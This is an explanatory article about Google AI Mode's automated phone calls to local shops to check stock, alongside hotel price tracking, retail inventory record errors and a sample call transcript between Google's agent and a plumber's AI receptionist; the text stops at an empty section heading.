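# Google AI Mode's automated phone calls to local stores to check stock

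## What did Google add in April 2026?

On 17 April 2026, Google announced that AI Mode, the part of its search engine where users converse with an AI model, would begin phoning nearby shops in the United States to ask whether they have a product a shopper wants. In these store calls, an automated voice asks about the item's stock, price and any special offers. The shopper is not on the call and gets a summary by text message or email. Google had offered store calls on its ordinary search page since November 2025. Since July 2025, it had also offered service-price calls, which ask hairdressers, garages and other service businesses about prices and available appointments.

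Google announced the April addition on its blog, as the fourth of seven tips for summer travellers. Its example is a traveller who has forgotten to pack prescription sunglasses and wants polarized clip-ons for ordinary glasses, but has no time to order them online. The traveller explains this to AI Mode in plain sentences, ending with "Where can I get some nearby?", and Google phones shops in the area and reports back. The example is sensible because an optician may well stock clip-ons that no website lists.

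In April 2026, Google said it would extend its existing store calls to AI Mode in the US "in the coming weeks", but did not say when it expected to finish. Its instructions for shoppers, as revised on 24 July 2026, list both Search and AI Mode as places to start a request (Google, 2025), so AI Mode users had the option by then. Google's *5 ways AI Mode in Search helps you enjoy the real world* also suggests asking Google to phone nearby shops about hiking gear.

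The practical difference for shoppers is how they can ask. The sunglasses request is 30 words long, while someone using an ordinary search box might type five. People do seem to give AI Mode more detail. Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds AI Shopping Tools Across Search, Gemini* reports that Vidhya Srinivasan, who runs Google's advertising and commerce business, said at a November 2025 briefing that shoppers' questions in AI Mode were 23 times longer than traditional searches. Kanchwala's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* reports that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, put the ratio at about three to one in October 2026. Pichai was talking about AI Mode queries in general, not just shopping, so the numbers need not conflict. A longer request gives Google more detail to ask the shop about, though shoppers should still include "near me" or "nearby", and Google still asks them a few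 questions before it calls.

The same blog post announced a change to hotel price tracking. People could already follow hotel prices for a whole city, and Google now let them track one particular hotel and get an email when its rates change significantly. Google put the tracking switch in ordinary Search, where it appears once a user looks up a hotel by name, and on its separate hotel site. The Tech Outlook reproduces a post of 17 April by Nick Fox, a senior vice president at Google, with the same directions: "When you search for a hotel on Google, toggle price tracking on". Some reporters have mistakenly described hotel tracking as part of AI Mode. Hwang, writing for the Korean outlet DigitalToday and citing TechCrunch, presented it and store calls as two new AI Mode features.

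The mistake is easy to make because AI Mode is part of Google Search and the blog post opens with a tip about planning trips in it. Hotel tracking was available worldwide from the day of the announcement, for signed-in users in English and Spanish, while store calls in AI Mode were still weeks away and only for the US. Price tracking came to AI Mode later, on 27 August 2026, when Byers (2026) announced it for flights in *3 new ways to plan and book travel in Search*.

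### The terms

AI Mode has its own tab in Google Search and answers questions in prose with links instead of a ranked list of pages. According to *Explaining AI Mode* (Rijo, 2026), a model breaks the user's question into many related searches, runs them at the same time and writes one answer from the results. The user can then ask follow-up questions. Google opened AI Mode in March 2025 as an experiment for paying subscribers in the US. In July 2026, Pichai (2026) said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that it had more than one billion monthly users, the same round number he had given in May. That count is worldwide, so it is a poor estimate of how many people can ask for a store call.

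AI Mode is also becoming less separate from the rest of Search. Pichai said in July that Google had joined AI Mode with AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries on the ordinary results page. By October, Kanchwala reports, he was describing a merger of both with traditional Search. If Google completes that merger, the April announcement will look like one stage in a longer rollout, and it will matter less which search box a shopper used.

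"Agentic" describes AI that carries out a task for its user, such as making a phone call, rather than only answering a question. Google uses the word freely. PYMNTS's *Google Adds AI-Powered Local Business Calling to Search* quotes Robby Stein, a vice president of product for Google Search, calling the service-price calls of July 2025 a "new, agentic capability". Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*, welcomed his audience to "the agentic Gemini era". The April blog post also applies the word to restaurant booking in AI Mode, where Google finds available tables but the diner has to follow a link to finish the booking. A store call fits the definition better because Google contacts a third party and brings back an answer it did not have.

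Gemini is the name of both Google's family of AI models and its assistant app, which had passed one billion monthly users by late October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). Store calls depend on the models, and shoppers do not need the app. According to Srinivasan (2025), in *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping*, Google uses Gemini to identify the best shops to call, suggest questions that suit the product and summarize the conversations.

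Duplex is Google's technology for automated phone conversations, first shown in 2018. Localogy's *Google Revisits the Lost Art of Calling Businesses For You* lists "the ill-fated Duplex" among Google's earlier attempts to make calls for people. Google still uses the name, and Srinivasan describes store calls as a Duplex feature with "a big Gemini model upgrade".

The Shopping Graph is Google's database of product listings, which dates from 2021 according to Google's *The AI platform shift and the opportunity ahead for retail*. The listings come from small local shops as well as global retailers and include details such as price, reviews and availability. Google's *Shop with AI Mode* gives a total of more than 50 billion listings, with over 2 billion refreshed every hour; Search Engine Land's *Google Search Universal Cart, expands UCP and AP2* gives a later total of 60 billion. A retailer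 can report each shop's stock through an inventory feed, which is a data file or connection to Google. Google adds local stock information from the database to the summary of its store calls, so a shopper may receive answers from shops that Google phoned alongside database entries for shops that it did not.

A Business Profile is a business's listing on Google Search and Maps. It gives details such as opening hours and, according to Google, can also show the products in the shop. The owner controls Google's automated calls in the profile's settings, which have one switch for calls about customers' bookings and enquiries and another for calls that check the profile's details. Google also phones some businesses to map their phone trees, the recorded menus where callers press or say an option before reaching a person.

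### From Duplex to AI Mode

- 2018: Google shows Duplex in public for the first time.
- January 2025: Google releases "Ask for Me", which phones local businesses with a user's questions, as a test for people who sign up to its Search Labs programme.
- 16 July 2025: Google launches service-price calls for users across the US, apart from five states.
- 13 November 2025: Google launches store calls in ordinary Search, under the label "Let Google Call".
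- 17 April 2026: Google announces that store calls will reach AI Mode in the US in the coming weeks.
- 24 July 2026: Google revises its instructions for shoppers, which now name both Search and AI Mode.

Accounts differ on whether the calls of July 2025 were the general release of "Ask for Me". Localogy treats them as one tool. Search Engine Roundtable's *How The Google Ask For Me Feature Works* (2025), published the day after the launch, reports that "Ask for Me" was still in Labs, where its writer was on the waiting list, and that the new feature was separate but worked in much the same way. The Roundtable account is more specific and is probably right about the formal status of the test. The distinction makes little difference to a shop, which gets an automated call from Google in either case.

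Moving from service-price calls to store calls was a larger step. A garage or dog groomer quotes a price for future work, which often depends on the job, while a toy shop has to say whether it has an item, and someone may have to check the shelf. Srinivasan presented the November feature as a replacement for calling nearby stores and waiting on hold. She also pitched it to merchants as a new way to bring people into their stores.

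Google has changed how it describes the option. In November 2025, shoppers tapped "get started" under "Let Google Call". In its July 2026 instructions, Google tells shoppers to scroll down until they see an offer to confirm that the item is in stock nearby, so they may not find the older label.

### Who can use store calls now

Store calls are available in the United States, except in Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana and Nebraska. They are free for shoppers and stores, according to Google's help page for businesses. Shoppers can start from Google Search or AI Mode and choose to get the summary by text, email or both.

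The range of products is less clear. In both November 2025 and July 2026, Google named toys, health and beauty products, and electronics, but it put "like" before the list, so these are only examples. The range is evidently wider. On launch day, Droid Life's *Google Wants to Call Local Businesses With AI to Find Item Availability* reported that the option appeared on a search for guitars, which don't clearly belong to any of the three groups. Google has also promoted the feature to AI Mode users with hiking boots, which don't fit the groups, and clip-on sunglasses, which fit only loosely. Google has not published the limits, so shoppers can only learn whether a product qualifies by searching for it and seeing whether the option appears.

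Google also doesn't name the supported languages on its help page for businesses, where it says only that automated calls are available for "select regions and languages", though all of Google's own examples are in English. It offers service-price calls in English to signed-in users over 18, on phones and computers. The same conditions may well apply to store calls, since the two features have much in common, but Google doesn't state them in its launch post or its instructions for shoppers.

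Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Can Now Call Local Businesses Using AI* reports that Google gave subscribers of its paid AI plans higher limits when service-price calls began. Google has announced no such distinction for store calls, and it has not said how many requests a person may make in a day or how many shops it will phone for each one. It also does not describe any way to have the shop set the item aside, so a traveller who learns that an optician has one pair of clip-ons left must still get there first or call and ask the shop to hold it.

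Google has also not said how many people use the feature. Pichai gave many user counts in his May and July 2026 speeches, including monthly totals for AI Mode and the Gemini app and the 140 million people who tried a question-answering tool on YouTube in June. In July, he did not say how many shoppers had requested a store call or how many shops had answered one.

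## Why are hotel prices tracked automatically while shops are phoned?

Hotels and booking sites already send Google their prices electronically, so Google can notice a change without contacting anyone. Shop stock is harder to track because many small shops send Google nothing about it, and large chains' own stock records are often wrong. If a shopper wants a particular item today, asking someone who can look at the shelf may be the best way to check.

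### Tracking one hotel

Users can track a hotel's price for particular dates. On a phone, the option is under the Prices tab. Google emails users if the price changes "significantly".

When the feature launched, Google hadn't said how big a price change had to be to count as significant, as Afar's *A New Google Feature Will Help You Find the Best Rates* pointed out. Google's help page on hotel search gives two percentages, but they belong to a different feature. Google labels a hotel a "Deal" if its price ratio is at least 15% lower than that of similar hotels nearby, and a "Great Deal" if it is at least 25% lower. The ratio compares current prices with the average over the past year. Suppose hotels in a beach town cost 20% more than usual during a festival, while one of them costs 4% less than its own usual price. The ratios are 1.20 and 0.96, so that hotel's ratio is 20% lower and it earns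 the "Deal" label. An alert has to compare a hotel's price for certain dates with its earlier price for the same dates. Google also uses the vague word "significant" for airfare alerts in *Track flights & prices*.

The older version of hotel tracking, reported in Android Authority's *Here's how Google Search can help you score a sweet deal* (27 March 2025), covers a destination instead of a single hotel. According to Google's *5 tips for summer travel prep*, users search for a place and dates, turn on tracking and get an email if prices "go down substantially" for any hotel in the results. Tracking takes into account filters, such as star rating or beach access, and the map area the user is viewing. This still suits someone who would be happy with any four-star hotel near the beach, while the April 2026 version suits someone going to a wedding at a particular hotel.

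Google also changed its wording from prices that go down to rates that change, which would cover increases too. Skift's *Google Now Tracks Individual Hotel Prices*, however, describes the new emails as price-drop alerts. An email about an increase could help someone deciding how long to wait before booking.

The alerts have a practical weakness, because many sites may sell the same room at different prices. Thrifty Traveler notes that Google lists dozens of booking options for the Waldorf Astoria Los Cabos Pedregal. Thrifty Traveler's writer only wants to book directly with Hilton, so an alert about a little-known travel site is no use, even though such a site might save $120 or more a night. Afar adds that two rates that look identical may have different terms. For example, one may include breakfast while the other is nonrefundable. It suggests booking a refundable rate and rebooking if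 the price drops, which seems like good advice.

### How hotel prices reach Google

Google treats a hotel price as the lowest price of a double room for a given check-in date and number of nights. By default, it accepts prices for up to 330 check-in dates and stays of up to 30 nights, so a single room can have 9,900 separate prices. Google stores these prices in a cache so that it can show them to users without checking with the hotel each time.

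Hotels and booking sites can keep that copy up to date in three ways, which Google sets out in its guide for them:

- Pull: Google regularly sends the partner's server a request for prices, covering up to 100 hotels at a time. It decides when a stored price is too old by looking at how that partner's prices have changed in the past. Most partners use this method by default, according to Google's *How to update your price settings in Hotel Center*.
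- Changed pricing: Google first asks the server which prices have changed since its last reply, and then requests only those. It does this every five minutes by default.
- Push: the partner sends Google new rates and room availability whenever they change. Google expects users to see the new prices within 15 to 20 minutes.

For hotels that advertise, Google can also request a price at the moment someone searches. It stores the answer for later searches.

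The sample data in Google's developer guide shows why an alert has to be for specific dates. A room with check-in on 7 June costs $209.99 for one night before taxes and fees, $614.97 for three nights, and $1,259.93 for seven, or about $180 a night. If a traveller is tracking the three-night stay and the hotel cuts its price to $540, then with changed pricing, the hotel's server includes that stay in its next list of changes, and Google requests the new price and stores it. Google needs no other information from the hotel to calculate that the stay is now 12% cheaper. Google hasn't explained how its alert software works, so this last step is an inference, and only Google knows whether a 12% drop is enough to trigger an email.

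Partners have reasons to send Google accurate prices for many dates. Google requires the price it shows to match the total on the partner's booking page, checks this regularly, and considers a partner's past accuracy when it ranks booking links. Partners that send prices for more combinations of dates can enter more of Google's advertising auctions. A small hotel with no programmers can still appear if it sells rooms through a booking site, which can send Google the prices.

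Hotel prices are also easier to track than shop stock because a hotel's booking system sets the price. If the system offers the room at $540, the guest pays $540. Google's copy may be some minutes out of date, and Google tells travellers to check the final cost before they book, but hotel staff don't have to physically check anything to confirm the rate.

### Flights and hotel booking in AI Mode

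On 27 August 2026, Google used the same kind of data to add travel tools to AI Mode itself. Byers announced that users planning a flight in AI Mode could type a request such as "track these flight prices for me". Once they confirm, Google emails them if prices change for that destination and those dates. The prices come from more than 300 airlines and travel sites. Google offers the tool in more than 180 countries and territories, but not in the European Economic Area. Byers did not announce an equivalent tool for hotels.

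For hotels, Google offers a booking tool instead of automated phone calls. A user in the US describes a trip in English, picks a hotel and selects "Continue on Google" beside a participating seller. The user then chooses a room, reviews details such as the cancellation policy and pays with Google Pay. Google named ten partners: Booking.com, Choice Hotels, Expedia, Hilton, Hotels.com, IHG, Marriott, Priceline, Trip.com and Wyndham. The hotel or booking site remains the legal seller and handles any problems. AI Mode also began to show prices for some flights and hotels in points or miles, but users have to redeem them on the partner's site.

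Byers told PhocusWire that partners receive only the data they need for the booking, not the traveller's earlier searches or conversation with AI Mode. He also said hotels could not pay for a better position in AI Mode's results, but left open the possibility of ads later. Google had not yet added flight booking. PPC Land (2026) noted that Google didn't say in its announcement whether it takes a commission on hotel bookings.

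By November, Google seemed to be bringing the booking tool to people who had not started in AI Mode. *Google Hotel Search Listings With Continue On Google To Book* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that ordinary hotel results now had a "Continue on Google" button, which took users into AI Mode to book. Google can take a traveller from a question to a paid reservation without a phone call because these ten partners' computers supply the prices and accept the orders. It has no such connection to an optician that sells clip-on sunglasses in its shop.

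### How shops report their stock

Google can track some shop prices automatically too. In November 2025, Srinivasan described a tool that lets shoppers choose an item, including its size and colour, and set a budget. Google notifies them when the price falls within that budget. At some online merchants, including Wayfair and Chewy, it can then buy the item if the shopper agrees. Google can do this because it already has the merchants' online listings, but it's much harder for Google to know whether a particular branch has the item in stock now.

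The Shopping Graph's size doesn't settle that question. Google (2026) advertises 2 billion updates an hour across 50 billion listings, or 4% of the total. If Google spread them evenly, updating every listing once would take about 25 hours, but it probably updates some far more often than others.

Each listing describes a product and its seller, so one model of headphones may have many listings. The total also includes both warehouses that ship nationwide and nearby shops, without separating them. Shoppers don't see most of the database either. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Heiko Hotz pitches 60 billion listings as fuel for shopping agents*, reports that Productrise found 95% fewer products in AI Mode than in standard search in July 2026.

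Google relies largely on inventory feeds to learn which stores have each product. It tells retailers to upload a feed every day, though they can ask Google to arrange more frequent updates. Google's *I want to add local inventory from a file to Merchant Center* says that prices and availability may change more than once a day. A shop that uploads at night and sells its last electric toothbrush at ten in the morning may therefore appear to have one until the next upload.

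A feed may not contain a real count. Google lets retailers enter a placeholder quantity for products they know are in stock, and any number other than zero makes the listing show "in stock". This is reasonable for shops that can't export exact quantities, but a shopper can't tell whether "in stock" means forty units or one.

Retailers have some alternatives to preparing a file themselves:

- A retailer can add a small piece of code to its website. According to Google's *How to upload your local inventory data to Merchant Center*, the code runs when a customer clicks something like "Check in-store availability", and sends the answer to Google as well. Google therefore learns about products that customers happen to check, and only if the shop's website has such a button.
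- The company that runs a shop's tills can send the data. Google's *Get started with the local feeds partnership program as a data provider* asks these companies for daily stock figures. If they don't have any, they can send a list of what the shop has sold, and Google uses it to predict the price and quantity of what is left.

The second option could help a small shop a lot because the till company does the technical work. But the quantity is only an estimate. If a shop normally sells a board game every few days and then sells none for two weeks, the game may be out of stock, or customers may have lost interest.

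Before a shop can send Google its prices and stock, it needs a verified Business Profile linked to an account in Merchant Center, Google's system for product data. It also has to join one of Google's local programmes and already have its products listed. For some features, Google checks that the submitted prices and availability match what is in the store. The owner of a single gift shop can't spread this work over hundreds of branches as a chain can. The shop's till may also record a sale as "accessories, $25" without identifying the product, which leaves no useful stock figure to send.

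Localogy's *Google AI Mode Can Now Find Local Products in Stock* describes Google's attempts over a few decades to get local stock data by connecting to shop tills and partnering with companies that collected it, including NearbyNow, Krillion and eBay's Milo. Localogy says the results were always uneven because retailers' systems vary so much, especially among small businesses. The article doesn't estimate how many small shops supply data. It calls phoning the shop one of the most reliable ways to check stock, which is plausible, but it doesn't test this claim.

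### How often stock records are wrong

Even if every shop sent Google a complete feed every minute, the feeds would still contain the many mistakes in the shops' own records. *Inventory Record Inaccuracy* (DeHoratius and Raman, 2008) examined nearly 370,000 stock records from 37 stores of one retailer and found that 65% were wrong.

The retailer doesn't seem to have been badly run. Chicago Booth's *When It Makes Sense to Pay Suppliers Late* gives matching figures for a company it calls Gamma, whose records had the wrong quantity for nearly 240,000 items across 37 stores. It describes Gamma as a leading public company with a good reputation for its operations.

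DeHoratius and Raman also found that differences between product categories accounted for 26.4% of the variation in errors, and differences between stores for only 2.7%. The rest was among items in the same category and store. So Google could not have solved the problem by ignoring a few careless branches of this chain. Independent shops probably differ from one another more than branches that share the same software and procedures.

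The 65% figure is easy to misread because researchers count a record as wrong if it differs from the true quantity by even one unit. ECR Retail Loss' *Improving Inventory Record Accuracy* explains that a store with 10,000 products and exact matches on 8,000 has an accuracy rate of 80%, whatever the size of the other 2,000 errors. If the computer shows 12 boxes of building bricks and the shelf holds 11, the record is wrong, but a shopper can still buy a box. The chance of a wasted trip is surely much lower than 65%.

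A later audit found the same rate in another country and a different kind of shop. ECR Retail Loss' *Fix Broken Inventory Records to Grow Sales by 11%*, published in June 2025, summarizes a study of more than 24,000 products in 11 stores of a large British grocery chain. About 65% of products had inaccurate records. Most errors were small, with a median of three or four units, depending on whether the record was too high or too low. Records were more often too high, which can make a product appear in stock when there is none. According to Supply Chain Now's *The Sales You're Losing to an Inventory Record*, the research has since appeared in the *Journal of Business Logistics*.

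The grocery researchers then compared two similar stores, only one of which counted all its stock and corrected its records. The count raised that store's total sales by 11% over the next two months. The gains came from products whose records had been too high, and sales of the others showed no meaningful change. One would expect this if some shelves had been empty but nobody reordered because the computer showed stock. This was only one pair of stores, though, and the figure could easily have been different in another. Earlier research by ECR Retail Loss with eight retailers had estimated that correcting the records could raise sales by 4–8%.

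These studies don't report how often a product marked "in stock" was completely missing, which is what a shopper most needs to know. Their data also come from large chains with formal stock systems, whereas the owner of a small toy shop may know from memory what is on every shelf or have no records.

### Why the errors happen

Theft is the simplest cause of wrong stock counts. A store's computer subtracts an item when a cashier scans it, so a stolen item stays in the count. A broken or spoiled item also stays in the count if an employee throws it away without recording it.

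A single scanning mistake can make the stock counts for two products wrong. Suppose a customer buys a red water bottle and a blue one at the same price, and the cashier scans the red one twice. The shop now has one more red bottle than its computer shows and one fewer blue. The total and the money in the till are both right, so nobody has a reason to look for the mistake.

Goods can also be misplaced while the shop's stock record remains correct. If a customer picks up a phone charger and leaves it among the greeting cards, the shop still owns it, but the next customer won't find it, and neither will an employee who only looks where the chargers belong.

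Some errors in stock records begin before the goods reach the shop. Supply Chain Management Review describes a large electronics retailer where the records for 25% of products were wrong before a new store opened. No customers had yet stolen or moved anything, so the errors most likely came from the warehouse that supplied the store. Electronics is one of the categories Google names for store calls.

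In the British grocery stores, errors were more common for products with larger stocks, more frequent deliveries or short shelf lives. Products on promotion had fewer errors, which the researchers attributed to closer attention from staff. Shelf life won't matter for toys or sunglasses, but frequent deliveries create more chances to miscount almost any product. DeHoratius and Raman found that regular checks help. However, checks take staff time, and new errors start to build up as soon as the count ends.

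### One on the computer, none on the shelf

Suppose an optician has one pair of clip-on sunglasses left, and its computer correctly shows one in stock. On Monday afternoon, someone steals the pair. The computer still shows one, and the shop sends that number to Google that night. On Tuesday, Google tells a shopper that the clip-ons are in stock, and the shopper drives across town to find that they're gone.

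The mistake can last for weeks. Suppose the optician's software orders more when the count reaches zero. The count can't fall to zero through a sale, because there's no pair left to sell, so the software doesn't place the order until an employee notices the gap and corrects the record.

Faster uploads won't help either, because an hourly feed would send Google the same wrong number more often. Sales data wouldn't reveal the error, since it would show no sale of the last pair whether the pair was missing or still hanging in the store.

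A phone call can break this cycle only if the person who answers checks the rack. Someone who looks at the computer instead will say there is one left, and the shopper will get the same wrong answer but find it more convincing coming from the store. Busy staff may well use the computer, since it takes a few seconds and they can stay at the till.

Calls can also correct the opposite mistake. If a customer returned a pair this morning and nobody has scanned it yet, a feed would show none in stock, but the employee who accepted the return would know that the shop has one.

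Errors in a shop's stock records matter most when it keeps only a few of an item. If the computer shows 40 bottles of shampoo and is wrong by four, every shopper who comes in that morning can still buy one, but if it shows one pair of clip-ons and the count is too high by one, there are none. Opticians, guitar shops and outdoor shops keep many products in such small numbers, and these are also the products that shoppers are most likely to need in a particular size or model.

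### What a call adds, and what it can't promise

Calling lets Google reach shops that send it no stock data. It can also answer questions that don't fit in a feed. For example, an optician is a better source than a stock file on whether clip-ons will cover unusually wide glasses. An employee might also mention that the last pair is a scratched display model, that more will arrive on Thursday, or that a different brand would work. And because Google asks about special offers, a shopper may learn about a discount the shop has advertised only on a sign in the window.

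When Google phones a shop, it learns only what is in stock at that moment. Google can keep comparing hotel prices without bothering anyone at the hotel, but to track a shop's stock the same way, it would have to keep phoning, and few shopkeepers would put up with that for long.

The risk that an item sells before the shopper arrives depends on how fast it sells. If customers buy it independently of one another, at an average rate of r an hour, the chance that at least one sells within t hours is 1 − e^(−rt). Suppose an optician sells three pairs of clip-ons in a 60-hour week, or 0.05 an hour, and has one pair left. A shopper who arrives two hours after the call has about a 10% chance of finding it gone. For the last one of a popular toy that sells once an hour in December, the chance is about 86%.

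These rates are invented, but the difference is realistic. "How many do you have?" is also a better question than "Do you have it?", because if the toy shop had four left instead of one, the chance of selling out within two hours would fall from 86% to about 14%.

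## What happens between a shopper's request and the answer?

Google asks the shopper a few questions before calling stores, then provides a summary about half an hour later. The shopper isn't on the line, so the voice agent (the software that speaks for Google on the call) can only pass on what the shopper told Google beforehand.

### Making the request

The search has to include "near me" or "nearby", which Google takes as a sign that the shopper wants to buy from a local store. Google says these words also prompt AI Mode to show information about what is in stock in the area. Many people will skip the call if AI Mode already lists the right hiking boots at a store a mile away.

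Shoppers who accept the offer of a call get a few questions that depend on the product. 9to5Google (2025) reported that they can give a price range, brands and other details. In TechRadar's *I tried every new Google AI shopping feature*, a reviewer looking for an Oribe hair product had to specify which one he wanted, give his location and then confirm his email address.

Srinivasan says that Gemini suggests "helpful questions to ask based on the product you want". She could mean the questions Google asks the shopper, those it asks the shop, or both. The two sets need to match, since asking a shopper for the width of their lenses is only useful if the agent passes it on to the optician. Search Engine Journal reports that at the November 2025 briefing she connected the choice of questions with consideration for merchants, and spoke of "having a very clear idea about exactly what to ask".

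When Google launched the form for service-price calls in July 2025, users had to choose from pre-selected options, such as "bath" or "nail trimming" for a pet, a Google spokesperson told PYMNTS. The form also asked for the animal's breed and size, according to Search Engine Journal, and let users ask for an appointment within 48 hours. Google then wrote a summary of the request for the user to check. Before submitting it, the user had to agree that Google could call businesses and share the details.

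Google's listed steps for store calls don't include showing shoppers a summary of their request to check, but one could help. The traveller in Google's April example wants clip-ons "that fit over my current glasses". Opticians sell clip-ons, which attach to the frame, but many also sell "fit-overs", which are complete sunglasses worn over regular glasses. If a summary showed that Google was about to ask for fit-overs, the traveller could correct the mistake before Google phoned any opticians.

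### Which shops Google phones

For service-price calls, Google chose businesses by their traditional local search rankings, a spokesperson told Search Engine Journal in July 2025. It phoned only those that appeared in the search results and met the user's criteria. *Have AI Get Prices* (Fisher, 2026) lists the traditional ranking factors as relevance, distance and prominence, so a garage has a better chance of getting a call if its listing matches the search, it is close to the customer and it is well known.

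Google has not confirmed that it chooses shops for store calls in the same way. Srinivasan says only that Gemini helps "identify the best stores to call", and "best" could mean the shops that rank highest or the ones most likely to have the product. The top result for "toy shop near me" may not sell model trains, while a hobby shop further down the page does. Google could use the ranking to draw up a list and have Gemini pick the shops most likely to have the product. That would fit both statements, but it is a guess.

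A language model could help with this step. Opticians are the obvious place to look for clip-on sunglasses, but some pharmacies and fishing shops sell them too, and a search limited to opticians would miss those shops.

Fisher believes that Google has also begun to favour businesses that answer the phone and give clear information. This is plausible, because Google has little reason to keep phoning a number that nobody answers. But Fisher offers no data for it, and his company, Steady Demand, sells help with Google listings. He also points out that if a business doesn't pick up, the customer won't get its prices from that call.

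Google may not phone a shop for every request. It tells businesses that it limits the number of calls "for the same info", so if two shoppers ask about the same toy on the same morning, it might give the second shopper the answer it got for the first. Google hasn't said whether it does this or how old a reused answer can be. A reused answer could easily be wrong if the toy sells quickly.

Google also makes some stock calls that no shopper requested. It lists checking "the status of in-demand inventory" as a reason to phone businesses, separate from customers' requests. An employee who gets a call about this year's popular toy therefore can't assume that somebody is waiting to buy it.

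### The wait and the message

For service-price calls, Google says a reply takes about 30 minutes. If none has arrived by then, Google asks users to keep waiting but gives no deadline. If it still can't reach any businesses, it emails recommendations of providers who may offer the service, and the user then has to phone them. Google kept these rules when it later added a notice about new settings to the page.

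Google gives no waiting time in its instructions for store calls, and in April 2026 it promised only to send the details "shortly after" the calls. The wait seems to be about half an hour. When a Droid Life writer requested a store call in Portland on launch day, Google told him on screen that it could take up to 30 minutes. TechRadar's reviewer got his email about half an hour after he sent his request.

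Google's help index includes the title *Use AI Mode to check local availability and pricing*, so Google may now present stock and price calls as a single tool in AI Mode. That would be another reason to expect similar waits for both.

Shoppers who ask late in the evening may wait much longer. Whitwam (2025) reports in *Google is rolling out conversational shopping—and ads—in AI Mode search* that Google calls stores only during business hours. A traveller who discovers at 11 p.m. that the sunglasses are missing can't get an answer from an optician before morning. Google hasn't explained whether it would hold the request overnight or ask the traveller to try again.

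The email TechRadar's reviewer received listed nearby health and beauty stores and summarized what each had said about the product. He found this more reliable than anything he could have compiled from online listings. But he doesn't mention going to any of the stores, so this was his impression, not a test of the email's accuracy.

Summaries of service-price calls also show which businesses didn't answer. Fisher says Google may group them under a heading such as "Businesses we couldn't reach". A customer who sees this heading knows that those businesses haven't turned the job down and may be worth another try.

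Google hasn't said what shoppers receive if no store answers. They may still get the Shopping Graph's stock listings for other nearby stores, which Srinivasan says the message includes. If an optician says it has the clip-ons and an equally close pharmacy only lists them, the optician is the better first choice because its answer is probably more recent.

### A call about a burst pipe

In February 2026, Fisher published the full transcript of one Google call to a plumbing company about service prices. The company uses an AI receptionist, so both ends of the call were automated. The receptionist referred to the next day as Saturday, January 10th, so the call took place on Friday, January 9th.

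The company's line began with a notice that it may record all communication. A cheerful voice then introduced itself as Erin from Dream Team. Google's agent said it was calling for a customer and added, "This is an automated service from Google and the call is monitored and recorded." It then asked when the company could "repair leaking or burst pipe outdoors". Few people would phrase it that way, so the wording probably came straight from an option on the form.

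The disclosure resembles the examples in Google's *Help protect against fraudulent calls and texts*. In one example, the agent says it is helping people find restaurants, explains that the service is automated and records the call, and asks whether the restaurant has vegetarian dishes. The agent in the examples also says that the recordings help improve Google's services, which the agent in the plumbing call did not mention.

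Google has not published its wording for store calls, but Whitwam reports that the caller identifies itself as a robot on those too. This may not reassure employees who have heard many scammers claim to be from Google, since a scammer can say the same thing. A better test is what the caller asks for, and Google says its automated callers won't ask a business to pay money, sign up for a service or give personal information.

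After Google's agent identified itself, the receptionist, "Erin", said that it was a virtual assistant too and asked for the customer's name and address to find the right schedule. The agent didn't have the customer's name or full address, but it said that the customer was in Villanova, ZIP code 19085, and needed the repair within 48 hours. Erin confirmed that the company served the area, then asked again for the full name and address, along with a phone number.

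Google's agent ended the loop between the two programs by apologizing, repeating that it didn't have those details, and asking only for "a general idea of your availability" over the next 48 hours. The receptionist could give that without a customer's record, and offered 4 p.m. to 8:30 p.m. that day or 8 a.m. to 8:30 p.m. on Saturday.

The agent repeated the two times correctly, said "that works" and asked for a rough estimate. The receptionist gave a diagnostic fee of $69, or $39 for members, and explained that a technician would estimate the repair cost after assessing the problem. The agent repeated both fees, said that was all the information it needed, thanked the receptionist and said goodbye.

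Fisher calls the exchange clean and efficient. The call produced two possible times and a fee, but not the cost of the repair, which a human caller probably couldn't have learned by phone either. The agent also failed to ask some easy questions. It didn't ask what membership costs, so the customer can't tell whether the $39 fee is a bargain, and it didn't ask about Sunday, although the 48 hours ran into Sunday afternoon or evening. Fisher didn't publish the summary Google sent afterwards, so it isn't clear whether the customer learned that the $69 covered only the diagnosis.

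This is also a single call, which Fisher chose to illustrate an article recommending AI answering services. A busy human receptionist might have hung up when the agent couldn't give a name, or answered the first question in ten seconds.

### Why nothing is reserved

Someone answering the phone could easily think "that works" meant the customer wanted the appointment. But the agent had given no name, street address or phone number, so the company couldn't book it. Google says that service-price calls do not create a booking. Customers have to contact the business themselves once they have the information, and by then someone else may have taken the four o'clock slot.

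For products in a store, the only calls Google lists are to confirm the price and availability. Google also books some appointments by phone, but customers have to ask for this separately. They give details such as the preferred time, the type of service and the size of the party, and Google calls the business to make the booking.

People who want a plumber can also now book one without a call. Schwartz (2026) reported in November, in *Google AI Mode With Home Services Booking Integration*, that AI Mode had added booking buttons to listings for home services. The partners include Angi and Thumbtack, two online marketplaces for home services. The customer in Villanova might now be able to book a repair in AI Mode if a suitable plumber works with one of these partners.

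### The same steps for clip-on sunglasses

A store call about the clip-ons would probably go much like the plumbing call. Google's agent would say it was an automated service calling on a customer's behalf, then ask whether the optician had polarized clip-on sunglasses in stock. An optician doesn't need a customer's name or address to check stock, so the most awkward part of the plumbing call shouldn't come up.

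The optician may well ask something else, such as the size of the traveller's lenses. If Google had asked for this on the form, the agent could answer. Otherwise it would have to admit that it doesn't know, as it did with the plumber's receptionist, and ask something more general, such as which sizes the shop has. The optician might reply that there are several and that the traveller should bring the glasses in, which would be a good answer for someone who is wearing them.

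Checking the rack may also take the optician longer than the few moments the AI receptionist needed to check its schedule, and Google hasn't said how long its agent will stay on the line.

The agent would then ask about the price and any special offers. If it repeated the answers back, as it did on the plumbing call, the optician could correct mistakes. For example, if the agent said, "So you have polarized clip-ons for $30," the optician might explain that the $30 pair is only tinted and the polarized ones cost $45. But repeating an answer won't help if the optician is wrong about what is on the rack.

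The call doesn't reserve the clip-ons, so anyone can still buy them. Google adds the optician's answer to those from other shops and sends the traveller a message. It might show one shop with polarized clip-ons at $45, another with none, and a pharmacy that Google didn't phone but that lists some in stock.

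## How does the software hold a phone conversation?

To hold a phone conversation, software has to understand the other person, choose a reply and speak it before that person gives up. Google explained in 2018 how the original Duplex did this, and in November 2026 it described a newer version that makes calls for users of the Gemini app. Google hasn't published the design of the system behind store calls, but it says those calls also use Duplex, so these two descriptions are the best guide available.

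### Why phone calls are hard for software

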